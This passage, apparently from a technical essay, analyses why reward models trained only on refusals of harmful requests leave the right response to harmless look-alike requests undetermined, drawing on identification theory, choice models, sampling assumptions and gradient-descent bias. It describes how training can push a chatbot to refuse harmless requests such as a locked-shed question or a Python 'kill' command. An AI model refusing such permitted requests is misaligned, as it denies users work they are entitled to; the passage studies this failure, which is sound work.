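The increase from 16 to 144 comes entirely from the missing requests. Skalse and colleagues mostly study the ambiguity that would remain even with complete data on behaviour in a fixed environment. They conclude that, for most of the data sources they examine, this ambiguity does no harm if the goal is to find the best behaviour in the same environment. But when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another where very different situations can arise, they write that it will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency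 to prefer some solutions over others.

They also prove that much smaller differences between environments can leave a learned reward almost unconstrained. That theorem relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't apply to a reward function that scores only a request and a response.

Some uses of a reward function would require more information than even a complete record of choices could provide. Suppose a chatbot loses 2 points whenever it passes a request to a human reviewer. Whether it should do so depends on how many points it would lose by making a mistake, but a demonstrator who always picks the best response reveals only which response is best.

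### If only H1 and H2 ever arrive

The missing requests would do no harm if nobody ever sent them. Suppose every user asks about the neighbour's lock or the threatening letter. The chatbot then needs only the best responses to H1 and H2, which the data supply. "Avoid harm" and "refuse always" would produce identical chatbots, and nobody would ever discover which of the two it had learned. (Indifference would remain a problem, because a tie gives the chatbot no reason to refuse.)

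Lazzati and colleagues built this idea into their 2024 definition of the feasible set, which requires a reward function to make the expert's action best only in the situations the expert reaches. The older definition required this in every possible situation. They prove that it doesn't matter what a feasible reward favours elsewhere, because an agent trained to do as well as possible from the same starting point will never get there if it acts as the expert did. For example, a robot that follows the expert's route through a building never enters the rooms the expert avoided.

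A chatbot has much less control over which situations it faces, because users choose the requests. If the demonstrator never dealt with a fraction *q* of the requests, two reward functions that both make refusal strictly best for H1 and H2 can lead to different responses on up to that fraction. With a million requests a day and *q* at 1%, the responses could differ on up to 10,000 requests a day.

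Conversations complicate this slightly, because a response can affect what the user asks next. If partial help with H1 tends to prompt a follow-up question, a demonstrator who looks ahead would consider the value of answering it when deciding whether to refuse. Skalse and colleagues find that, for this reason, rewards in situations the expert never visited can vary greatly but can't be so high that the expert should have gone there. A refusal of H1 would therefore put some limit on the rewards available later in that conversation, but not on the reward for B1, which comes from someone else.

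### More demonstrators and more requests

More demonstrations never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues show this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. They assume an upper limit *ε* on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score, find the rewards that satisfy each limit, and keep only those that satisfy all of them.

A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

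*ε < α / n*,

where *n* is the number of situation-action pairs that earlier demonstrators covered, and *α* is the share of the new demonstrator's behaviour that falls outside those pairs. (Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that none is negative and they add up to one.) Someone who only refuses H1 again has an *α* of zero, so can't meet this condition. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but in this example there is no doubt about the result, because another refusal of H1 only repeats two inequalities already on the list.

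Kim and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that had to do arithmetic by calling five tools. Each demonstrator knew how to use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model scored a correct response above one with at most one mistake about 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five, even though each demonstrator performed poorly alone. A constant reward would have scored 50%. The demonstrators were useful together because each covered something different, whereas refusals of burglary requests all cover the same kind of case.

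Refusals of new kinds of harmful request would shrink the set of reward functions that fit the record, but covering every request this way would be hopeless. Lazzati and colleagues show how hopeless in a 2025 paper, with a proof that uses two abstract actions, which can stand for refusing and answering. If refusing is worth the same number *θ* for each of *S* possible requests, and answering is always worth zero, the whole reward function is a single number.

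If the demonstrator refuses all *S* requests, *θ* can be anything from zero up to its maximum. If they refuse all but one, only zero fits, since refusing must be at least as good as answering for the refused requests and no better for the exception. A learner who has checked all but one of the requests still can't tell which case applies. An algorithm guaranteed to estimate the feasible set accurately therefore needs at least *S* demonstrations in the worst case, even under this drastic assumption.

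Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a grade that measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible score under a given reward. If all *S* requests are equally common and *θ* is positive, the demonstrator who makes a single exception falls short by only *θ/S*. With a million requests, this is a millionth of *θ*, so a positive *θ* is very nearly compatible with what the demonstrator did. The grade avoids an unreasonably strict test, but it doesn't help with B1, because changing the rewards for B1 has no effect on how well the refusals of H1 and H2 score.

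### Demonstrators who sometimes slip

So far the demonstrator has always chosen a best response. Real people are less reliable, and their mistakes can reveal how strongly they feel. A common model, known as softmax or Boltzmann choice, makes the chance of each response proportional to *exp(β · r(x, y))*. A larger *β* means fewer mistakes. Dividing the chance of refusing by the chance of answering in full and taking the logarithm gives

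*log [P(refuse) / P(answer in full)] = β · m(x)*,

where *m(x)* is the refusal margin. If a demonstrator refuses a request 90 times for every 10 times they answer it, the log-odds are about 2.2. At *β* = 1, which is called unit temperature, the refusal margin is therefore 2.2. At *β* = 2 the margin would be 1.1, so choices alone reveal differences in reward only up to scale.

Noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, at exactly the rates the model predicts. If someone presses the wrong button 1% of the time, whatever the request, their mistakes don't show how strongly they prefer one option to the other.

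If a demonstrator never answers, there are no mistakes to count. Suppose they refuse 300 times out of 300, and each choice is independent. If the chance of answering were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the chance of answering is below about 1%, and at unit temperature the refusal margin is at least

*log(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6*.

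There is no corresponding upper limit:

| Refusal margin | Chance of answering each time | Chance of 300 refusals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | More than 99.99% |

Reward functions with higher margins fit a record of refusals better, but above a margin of about 10 the fit hardly improves. After 300 requests, a demonstrator who mildly disapproves of burglary (a margin of 10) looks the same as one who is horrified by it (a margin of 20).

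A larger sample would help set the missing upper limit on the margin. After 300,000 refusals and no answers, the lower limit would be about 11.5. If the softmax model is right and the margin is finite, the demonstrator must eventually answer, and the margin could be estimated from how often it does. More examples would not supply the missing rewards for B1 and B2.

The figure of 4.6 also assumes that all 300 requests have the same refusal margin. This is reasonable if they are rewordings of H1, but much less reasonable if they range from burglary to rude letters. Suppose the demonstrator is certain to refuse 299 of them and has a 50% chance of refusing the last, which therefore has a margin of zero. The demonstrator would still refuse all 300 half the time. If each request has its own margin and appears only once, a single refusal shows with 95% confidence only that the margin is above about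 −2.9, so the demonstrator might still answer that request most of the time.

In general, the limit is 4.6 divided by *β*, so a more reliable demonstrator implies a smaller margin. For someone who almost never makes mistakes, the limit falls towards zero, which is all the original inequalities required.

### Extrapolating from similar requests

Manski (1992) shows in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that assuming similar cases have similar outcomes doesn't help predict outcomes for cases unlike any in the data, because the assumption doesn't specify how close two cases must be before their outcomes are close. The obvious way to link B1 to H1, which is to assume that similar requests deserve similar treatment, has the same problem.

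A stronger assumption can produce a prediction, but if the assumption is wrong only about cases outside the data, no one can detect the mistake from the data.

With refusal-only data, even a precise assumption about similarity can only support refusing. Suppose H1 has a refusal margin of at least 4.6, and we assume that the margins of H1 and B1 differ by at most 3. Then B1's margin is at least 1.6, so the chatbot should refuse to help the shed owner. If we assume they differ by at most 6, B1's margin is at least −1.4, and the best response remains unknown. However small the assumed difference, it can't show that the chatbot should answer, because H1's margin has no upper limit and so B1's has none either.

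## How much depends on why the demonstrator refused?

The four inequalities from H1 (the neighbour's lock) and H2 (the threat to a colleague) rest on the assumption that the demonstrator could have given any of three responses and picked the best one. But people also refuse because they were ordered to or because they don't know the answer, and their refusals may be worded identically. Some of the inequalities are then unsupported, so even more reward functions fit the refusals.

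### Other ways to end up refusing

Real training data contain many kinds of refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) sorts more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets into 16 categories. Some categories cover requests the model should not fulfil, for instance because the answer would expose someone's private details, and others cover requests it cannot fulfil because it lacks a skill, a file or the ability to produce images. The reasons can overlap. A text-only model has both kinds of reason to decline to draw a gory picture, and its refusal may not show which one mattered.

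Imagine four people who all refuse H1 without freely choosing from the full menu.

A contractor has instructions to refuse anything about locks, and thinks the instructions are silly. If breaking them would cost the contractor the equivalent of *c* points, the refusal shows only that

*r(H1, refuse) ≥ r(H1, answer in full) − c*,

and the same goes for partial help. If *c* is 10, the contractor could value either answer at up to 10 points more than refusing. The refusal isn't clear evidence about the employer's values either, because someone who writes a blanket rule about locks may accept a few bad refusals to keep the rule short.

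Another demonstrator doesn't know how to pick a lock. They couldn't have given a full answer, so their refusal doesn't show whether they preferred refusing to giving one. But they could have explained roughly how locks work, so it still shows that they preferred refusing to giving partial help.

A third demonstrator has 400 requests to get through by five o'clock and pastes a stock refusal under anything that mentions crime. This demonstrator's choice to refuse doesn't depend on the rewards at all.

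The last had a form with two buttons, "refuse" and "comply". Refusing was at least as good as complying, but partial help wasn't available.

| Why the person refused H1 | Refusing is at least as good as partial help | Refusing is at least as good as a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice from all three responses | Follows | Follows |
| Obeyed a rule | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
| Didn't know how to pick a lock | Follows | Doesn't follow |
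| Refused by default | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
| Had no option to help in part | Doesn't follow | Follows |

An inequality may be true even if it doesn't follow from the refusals. For example, the person pasting refusals may well disapprove of burglary, but the refusals aren't evidence that they do.

In public data, it is often impossible to tell whether a refusal followed a rule. Developers usually give a chatbot its instructions in a system message, which the user doesn't see. Von Recum and colleagues left refusals based on such instructions out of their final categories, partly because most public datasets don't include system messages.

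The same difficulty arises when a language model wrote the demonstrations, as DeepSeek R1 did for Olmo 3. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the internal activity behind different kinds of refusal in Google's Gemma 2. Refusals on safety grounds form one cluster, and refusals for lack of ability or information form another. But a reward model trained on a language model's responses gets only the text, not the internal activity that distinguishes these reasons.

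### When nobody recorded the menu

Economists often have to study choices without knowing what options people had. For example, someone studying which hospitals English patients choose may not know which ones the referring doctor offered. Economists usually assume that everyone could choose from the full list.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less, requiring only that each person had at least *κ* of the *D* existing options. Whichever options a person had, the one they chose must have been at least as good as *κ* − 1 others, so it is among the *D* − *κ* + 1 best.

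H1 has three possible responses. If the demonstrator had at least two of them available, a refusal shows that refusing was their first or second choice, in other words that it wasn't the worst. Applying this to both H1 and H2 gives the following counts, out of the 1,296 possible combinations of rankings for the four requests:

| Smallest menu the demonstrator might have had | What each refusal shows | Combinations that remain |
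|---|---|---|
| Three responses | Refusing ranks first | 144 |
| Two responses | Refusing ranks first or second | 576 |
| One response | Nothing | 1,296 |

Someone under strict orders to refuse is effectively in the bottom row.

The menu an analyst assumes can greatly change the conclusions. Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of any damage they pay for themselves. More than three in four households made choices that only a limited menu could explain. Once the method allowed for limited menus, fairly low risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. Some earlier studies had reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly strong. Similarly, a demonstrator could look more cautious than they are if an analyst assumes they turned down answers they never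 had the chance to give.

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes two ways to deal with not knowing which options people chose from. Researchers can add assumptions about how these menus form, or collect data that show what was on them. For refusals, some of this data is easy to get, because whoever designed the annotation form knows which buttons it had. It is harder to find out which answers a busy annotator thought of.

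### Habits that look like values

Refusing by default is the most awkward case, because a habit can imitate a preference perfectly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two responses without always looking closely. For a choice between refusing and answering in full, the model is

*log [P(refuse) / P(answer in full)] = η + β · m(x)*.

Here *m(x)* is the refusal margin the person would endorse after thinking it through. The multiplier *β* measures how much attention they pay to the difference, which can vary between comparisons. The default *η* is their tendency to pick the refusal regardless of content. Softmax choice is the special case with no default and the same *β* for every comparison.

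Xing proves that the choice probabilities alone can't separate these three quantities. For any set of probabilities strictly between zero and one, any reward function, and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce those probabilities exactly. In the proof, each default is the observed log-odds minus the product of the margin and the attention.

Suppose annotators prefer refusing H1 to answering it 90% of the time, so the log-odds are 2.2. All of these explanations fit equally well:

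| Default *η* | Attention *β* | Refusal margin *m(H1)* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 2.2 | 0 | Any number |
| 3.2 | 1 | −1 |

In the bottom row, the annotators would slightly prefer the full answer if they thought about it, but their habit of refusing outweighs that preference. Collecting more votes would not rule out any of the four explanations.

The same problem affects the lower limit of 4.6 that followed from 300 refusals in a row. If the model includes a default *η*, 4.6 is a lower limit on *η + β · m(H1)*, not on the margin alone. The margin could be zero if the default is 5.

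Xing shows that a reward model can fit the data well even when a habit has influenced the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators are simply fond of refusals, and this adds 3 points to every refusal they see. The standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds equal the difference in rewards, then fits perfectly, but the learned reward function scores every refusal 3 points too high.

Adding comparisons on harmless requests wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the true margin for B1 (the locked shed) is −2, the habit raises it to +1. The same annotators would then prefer refusing the shed's owner about 73% of the time, so new data on B1 would reinforce the error.

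Uneven attention can sometimes be detected, because it can make people's choices circular in a way that no reward function can represent. Xing looked for circles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. Pooling votes from many people and prompts could also have caused this, so it doesn't prove that attention was uneven. Refusal-only comparisons can't form a circle, so they can't reveal uneven attention in this way.

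### Separating what people want from how they act

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, present the most extreme version of this doubt. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.

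Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They call the proof trivial, and it is: choose a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. For a demonstrator who refuses everything, they would allow these three explanations, among many others:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Every response is worth 0 | Refuse by reflex |
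| Refusing is worth 1, anything else 0 | Pick the best response |
| Refusing is worth −1, anything else 0 | Pick the worst response |

More demonstrations wouldn't help. Examples of B1 and B2 (the Python process) would narrow the choice of reward function if the demonstrator always picked the best response. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without that assumption, the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This can lead a chatbot to choose badly. If nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy the chatbot adopts, there is some reward function, compatible with everything observed, under which the policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

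Manski objected to choosing the simplest explanation because nothing guarantees that the truth is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the preference for simplicity but show that it still gives bad results.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any such program contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each explanation in the table is that description plus a few lines of code, so each is about as short as an explanation can be.

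Flipping the signs also makes the program only slightly longer. Someone who dislikes harm and acts sensibly behaves the same way as someone who likes harm and always does the opposite of what they want. A realistic account has to be much longer than the explanations in the table, because it must describe human bias in detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

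The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and its claim that realistic accounts are long is a conjecture with only informal support. Another objection is that no one seriously suspects the demonstrator of loving burglary and acting perversely. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we rule this out by assumption rather than by observation. People can often agree about each other's motives because they share such assumptions.

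That reply seems right, but some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Ruling out the perverse burglary enthusiast carries almost no risk, but ruling out a tired contractor who pastes refusals is riskier because such contractors plausibly exist.

When researchers know the true rewards, they can test their assumptions about how people choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour in a simple simulated world. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more reward, while the alternative assumes that they prefer the one with better decisions.

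The two models make different predictions when people compare a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first car, because it has lost no points so far. The model based on good decisions predicted people's preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better behaviour. We can't run the same check on refusals unless we already know the rewards we want to learn from them.

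### Someone chose which requests to show

So far, we have treated each refusal as evidence only about the request it answers. But someone also chose to include H1 and H2 in the data and leave out B1 and B2. If the right rule were to refuse everything, it would be odd for the data to contain only harmful requests. This selection is the best reason to think that refusals are evidence about other requests.

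Suppose there are 100 possible requests, 10 of them harmful. A developer shows three refusals, all of harmful requests. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse everything" both fit these refusals.

Psychologists who study how people generalise distinguish two assumptions about where examples come from, as Navarro, Dry and Lee explain in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Under strong sampling, the developer draws examples from the requests that call for refusal. If the right rule is "refuse the harmful", there are 10 of these, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up on any draw. If the right rule is "refuse everything", there are 100, and the chance is 1 in 100. For three draws, with repeats allowed, the ratio is

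*(1/10)³ ÷ (1/100)³ = 1,000*.

The three examples therefore favour "refuse the harmful" by 1,000 to 1. Even someone who initially thought "refuse everything" was 50 times more likely would end up favouring "refuse the harmful" by 20 to 1.

Under weak sampling, the developer draws from all 100 requests without regard to the right response, then demonstrates the right response to each request drawn. The chance of drawing these three is (1/100)³ under either rule, and both rules require refusing them. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the examples are no evidence for one rule over the other.

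Reality may lie somewhere between the two. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone who tries four beers in Australia, all of about 4.6% alcohol. It would be rash to conclude that every beer is between 4% and 5%, because two of the four are the same brand and all of them come from one country. Their model gives each example a probability *θ* of being strongly sampled. In the 100-request case, three examples then favour "refuse the harmful" by *(1 + 9θ)³* to 1:

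| Probability *θ* that an example is strongly sampled | Odds for "refuse the harmful" over "refuse everything" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 166 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

In two experiments, most people generalised as if they believed in some mixture of this kind, though the mixture varied widely between individuals.

The right assumption for a safety dataset depends on how its makers collected it. If they listed everything they wanted the chatbot to refuse and sampled from the list, strong sampling is about right. If their job was to look for harmful requests, they would have collected the same three whether or not the chatbot should also refuse to discuss Python. The absence of Python questions would then show only what the team was working on. Rewordings of a single request also shouldn't count as independent samples.

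Even under strong sampling, the evidence favours small sets of requests and has no special connection with harm. Suppose that 12 of the 100 requests sound sinister, including the three in the data:

| Rule | Requests refused | Odds compared with "refuse the harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100 | 1,000 to 1 against |
| Refuse whatever sounds sinister | 12 | 1.7 to 1 against |
| Refuse the harmful | 10 | Even |
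| Refuse only these three requests | 3 | 37 to 1 in favour |

The way the developer chose the examples is strong evidence against a rule of refusing everything, but hardly any evidence against a rule of refusing requests that contain alarming words. That second rule is the mistake that would hurt the programmer in B2. The developer's choice also favours memorising the three examples, unless the learner has other reasons to expect a broader rule.

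### If the developer was trying to teach

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) models a teacher who picks examples to lead the learner to the right rule, rather than at random, and a learner who interprets the examples knowing this.

Eighteen people played a game to test the model. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else work out where it was. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band closest to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

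A harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one, such as B1, plays the same role as a point just outside the rectangle. Someone teaching "refuse the harmful" would show B1 being answered, while someone teaching "refuse everything" would show it being refused. Neither would use all three examples on harmful requests, where the two rules agree. If the developer was free to show answers as well as refusals, the examples probably weren't chosen to teach the difference between the rules.

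If the developer could show only refusals, the case for "refuse the harmful" would be stronger than under strong sampling. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between "refuse everything" and "refuse the harmful". One refusal of a harmless request would make it certain of "refuse everything". One refusal of a harmful request would leave "refuse everything" with a 1 in 11 chance.

In Shafto and colleagues' version of the model, teachers pick examples in proportion to how strongly each would make the learner believe the right rule. A teacher of "refuse everything" would then pick any particular harmful request once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, so a single refused harmful request favours "refuse the harmful" by 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The odds grow further if the learner and the teacher each take this reasoning into account.

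*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that participants demonstrated a task differently when they meant to teach it than when they were simply doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also learned better from the teaching demonstrations, even though it does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching.

However, Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that this kind of communication needs a shared understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something. That is doubtful for refusals, because one person may choose the requests while someone else, or another language model, writes the responses. Whoever writes the refusals then can't signal anything through the choice of requests, because they didn't make it.

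### Why ordinary training ignores the selection

Linguists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Children hear plenty of grammatical sentences but are seldom told which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that if the possible languages include every finite one and at least one infinite one, no method that learns from positive examples alone is guaranteed to settle on the right language, however many examples it gets. A learner whose guess is too broad never hears a sentence that contradicts it, while one that always guesses narrowly will revise its guess forever if the language is infinite.

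Refusals are positive examples of "requests to refuse", so if a learner has settled on "refuse everything", no further refusal can prove it wrong. Gold's theorem makes no assumption about how often each example appears, so a sentence's absence is never evidence that it is ungrammatical. Under strong sampling, where examples are drawn at random from the correct set, absence is evidence, and it gets stronger as the number of examples grows.

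Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, connect this difference to two kinds of machine learning. A generative learner models how the examples came about, so it can learn from what is missing. A discriminative learner only tries to label the examples correctly, however they were chosen. In their experiments, people could learn either way, depending on how the researchers presented the task.

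Ordinary training on refusals is discriminative. The probability of a request *x* and a response *y* under a given rule splits into two parts:

*log P(x, y | rule) = log P(x | rule) + log P(y | x, rule)*.

The first part is the chance that this request would be in the data, and the second is the chance of the response given the request. In the 1,000 to 1 example, all the evidence comes from the first part. The second part is the same under both rules, because both always refuse harmful requests.

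Fine-tuning on demonstrations normally uses only the second part, since it raises the probability of the response given the request. Training a reward model on comparisons similarly raises the probability of the annotator's choice given the request and the two responses. Both methods treat the requests as fixed inputs, so "refuse the harmful" and "refuse everything" get the same perfect score on the three refusals, even if the developer used strong sampling.

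Training this way keeps the learner from treating the mix of requests as evidence about values when developers chose it for other reasons, such as cost or availability. But the learner also ignores the mix when it is informative. A developer who left out harmless requests because the right response seemed obvious would have to provide that information another way, most simply by adding a few of those requests with their answers.

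## Which of the fitting rewards does training choose?

"Refuse the harmful" and "refuse everything" both fit the refusals perfectly, but ordinary training produces only one network. That network also scores B1 (the locked shed) and B2 (the Python process), which the refusals didn't cover. Those scores depend on the loss function, how the network represents requests, its starting weights and when training stops.

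### The Bradley–Terry loss

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formulated it in 1952, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) recount in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. It gives every competitor a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. In reward learning the competitors are two responses to the same request, and the strengths are their rewards:

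*P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))*.

Here *y⁺* is the response the annotator chose, *y⁻* is the other one, and *σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)* turns any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

When a refusal beats a full answer, the difference in rewards is the refusal margin *m(x)*, so the loss is

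*log(1 + e^(−m(x)))*.

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always fits a little better.

The loss depends only on differences in score between responses to the same request, so the learned scores don't show whether refusing H1 (the neighbour's lock) matters more than refusing H2 (the threat to a colleague).

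A single comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is either. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard training relies entirely on how the network generalizes between comparisons to infer that strength.

### Why there is no finite best fit

Three hundred refusals in a row put no upper limit on the refusal margin. Neither do comparisons that refusal always wins, so no finite margin fits those comparisons best.

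Lester Ford worked out the general condition in 1957. Draw the same arrows as in the consistency test, from the winner of each comparison to the loser. As Han and Xu's paper with Luo explains, a unique, finite best fit exists if and only if the arrows provide a route from every competitor to every other. Mathematicians call such a graph strongly connected. (The fit is unique only after fixing the average strength, since adding a constant to everyone changes nothing.)

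Refusal-only comparisons violate this condition because no arrow leads back to a refusal and no arrow connects the responses to H1 with the responses to B1.

A larger sample could add only the missing arrow back to refusal, which would appear if the full answer to H1 occasionally won. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also separates identification from the question of whether a particular sample gives a finite estimate.

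Infinite estimates also occur in ordinary data. Cai and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots using human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the smallest sample size they tried at which every sample gave a finite fit was 800 votes. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that infinite estimates appear as estimated win probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

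The margins of a reward model trained on refusals would therefore grow forever if nothing stopped them. In practice, developers run a limited number of training steps and may add a penalty on large weights.

### Two weights and one equation

If a reward model were a table with a separate entry for every request and response, training on H1 and H2 would leave the entries for B1 and B2 at their starting values. But a neural network uses the same weights for all requests, so changing the score of one response changes others.

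Which scores change together depends on the network's internal representation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a typical reward model as an encoder followed by a small scoring component. The encoder turns a request and a response into a list of features, and the scoring component turns those features into a score. If two inputs have the same features, they must get the same score. For example, if the features didn't include whose lock it was, H1 and B1 would have to have the same refusal margin.

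To see what happens when the encoder does register the difference, consider a reward model with only two weights. The weight *w₁* is the reward for any refusal, and *w₂* is an additional reward for refusing a harmful request. Answers score zero. The refusal margins are then

- *w₁ + w₂* for a harmful request, and
- *w₁* for a harmless one.

Comparisons on harmful requests depend only on the sum. All of these weights give the same margin of 6 on harmful requests, and so the same training loss:

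| *w₁* | *w₂* | Margin on harmful requests | Margin on harmless requests | Better response to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Refuse |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Refuse |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Neither |
| −6 | 12 | 6 | −6 | Answer |

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight to reduce the loss, in proportion to how much that weight affects the loss. Since the loss depends on *w₁ + w₂*, the two weights affect it equally, and every step changes both by the same amount. If they both start at zero, they stay equal.

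When the harmful margin reaches 6, both weights are therefore 3, and the harmless margin is 3. The reward model would predict that annotators prefer a refusal with probability 0.998 for a harmful request and 0.953 for a harmless one, even though no annotator has compared responses to a harmless request.

The figure of 6 depends on when training stopped. If gradient descent runs continuously at a fixed rate, the harmful margin *m* satisfies *m + eᵐ − 1 = 2t*, where *t* is the training time. The margin reaches 3 at time 11, 6 at time 204 and 9 at about time 4,060, so each further increase of 3 multiplies the training time by roughly twenty. The harmless margin is always half the harmful one.

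In economists' terms, training uses an extra rule to choose one member of the identified set. The rule favours small weights, so it picks 3 and 3, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds up to 6. Manski's complaint about preferring simple hypotheses applies here too, because being small doesn't make weights more likely to match the demonstrator's values.

### How much the encoding matters

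The equal split depends on having two features of equal size. Suppose the feature for refusing a harmful request has size *k* instead of 1, so that the harmful margin is *w₁ + k·w₂*. Gradient descent from zero then keeps *w₂* at *k* times *w₁*, and when the harmful margin is 6, the harmless margin is

*6 / (1 + k²)*.

With *k* = 2 the harmless margin is 1.2, and with *k* = ½ it is 4.8. A network that represents harmfulness strongly would give refusal a smaller advantage on harmless requests, but no value of *k* makes the margin negative.

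The reward function that training chooses depends on the network's features. If one weight rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other rewarded refusing harmless ones, comparisons on harmful requests would never change the second weight. The harmless margin would therefore stay at 0 instead of reaching 3, even though this network can represent exactly the same reward functions as the original one.

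The two-weight model alone can't show that a real reward model will prefer refusals even when requests are harmless. That depends on whether real networks have something like a general refusal feature and whether training uses it. There are reasons to expect both. Stock refusals resemble each other far more than burglaries resemble threatening letters, so "this response is a refusal" is an easy pattern to find. Reward models also rely on similar superficial patterns in other settings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on biases in preference models, reports that the models it tested preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time, and traces such biases to features that differ between the chosen and rejected responses in training data.

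### Adding one harmless comparison

If we add a single comparison in which the full answer to B1 beats a refusal, that comparison favours a negative *w₁*, while the harmful comparisons still favour a positive sum.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves where training ends up for models like this one, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and some choice of weights gets every training example right. The weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the limit as the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares, that get every comparison right by at least 1 point.

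With harmful comparisons alone, the requirement is *w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1*, and the smallest weights are (0.5, 0.5). The harmless comparison adds the requirement *−w₁ ≥ 1*. The smallest weights are then (−1, 2), which give a margin of 1 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones. This one comparison reverses the sign of *w₁* and determines the best response to every harmless request.

It settles them all only because this model treats all harmless requests alike. A real network might learn from B1 to score helping above refusing when someone is locked out, and still score refusing higher on B2 because of the word "kill".

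The theorem also describes the limit of endless training, where the number of examples of each kind doesn't matter, but that number matters a lot earlier in training. With 99 harmful comparisons and one harmless one, both weights rise together at first, because the harmful comparisons dominate. The harmless margin peaks at about 2, where the model predicts that annotators will prefer refusing B1 about 88% of the time. The harmless comparison starts to pull the margin down only after that. If a developer stopped training at the peak, the model would favor refusing B1 even though the training data included the harmless comparison needed to correct this.

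Stopping early is normal for reward models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), for instance, write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they typically passed through their data only once. The maximum-margin result also may not apply to every deep network. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. Lyu and Li saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers after the training error had reached zero. Large language models aren't homogeneous, so for them the maximum-margin direction is a guide to what training tends to do rather than a prediction.

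### The pretrained model as a prior

Developers build reward models by taking language models that have already learned from huge amounts of text and adding a component that outputs a score.

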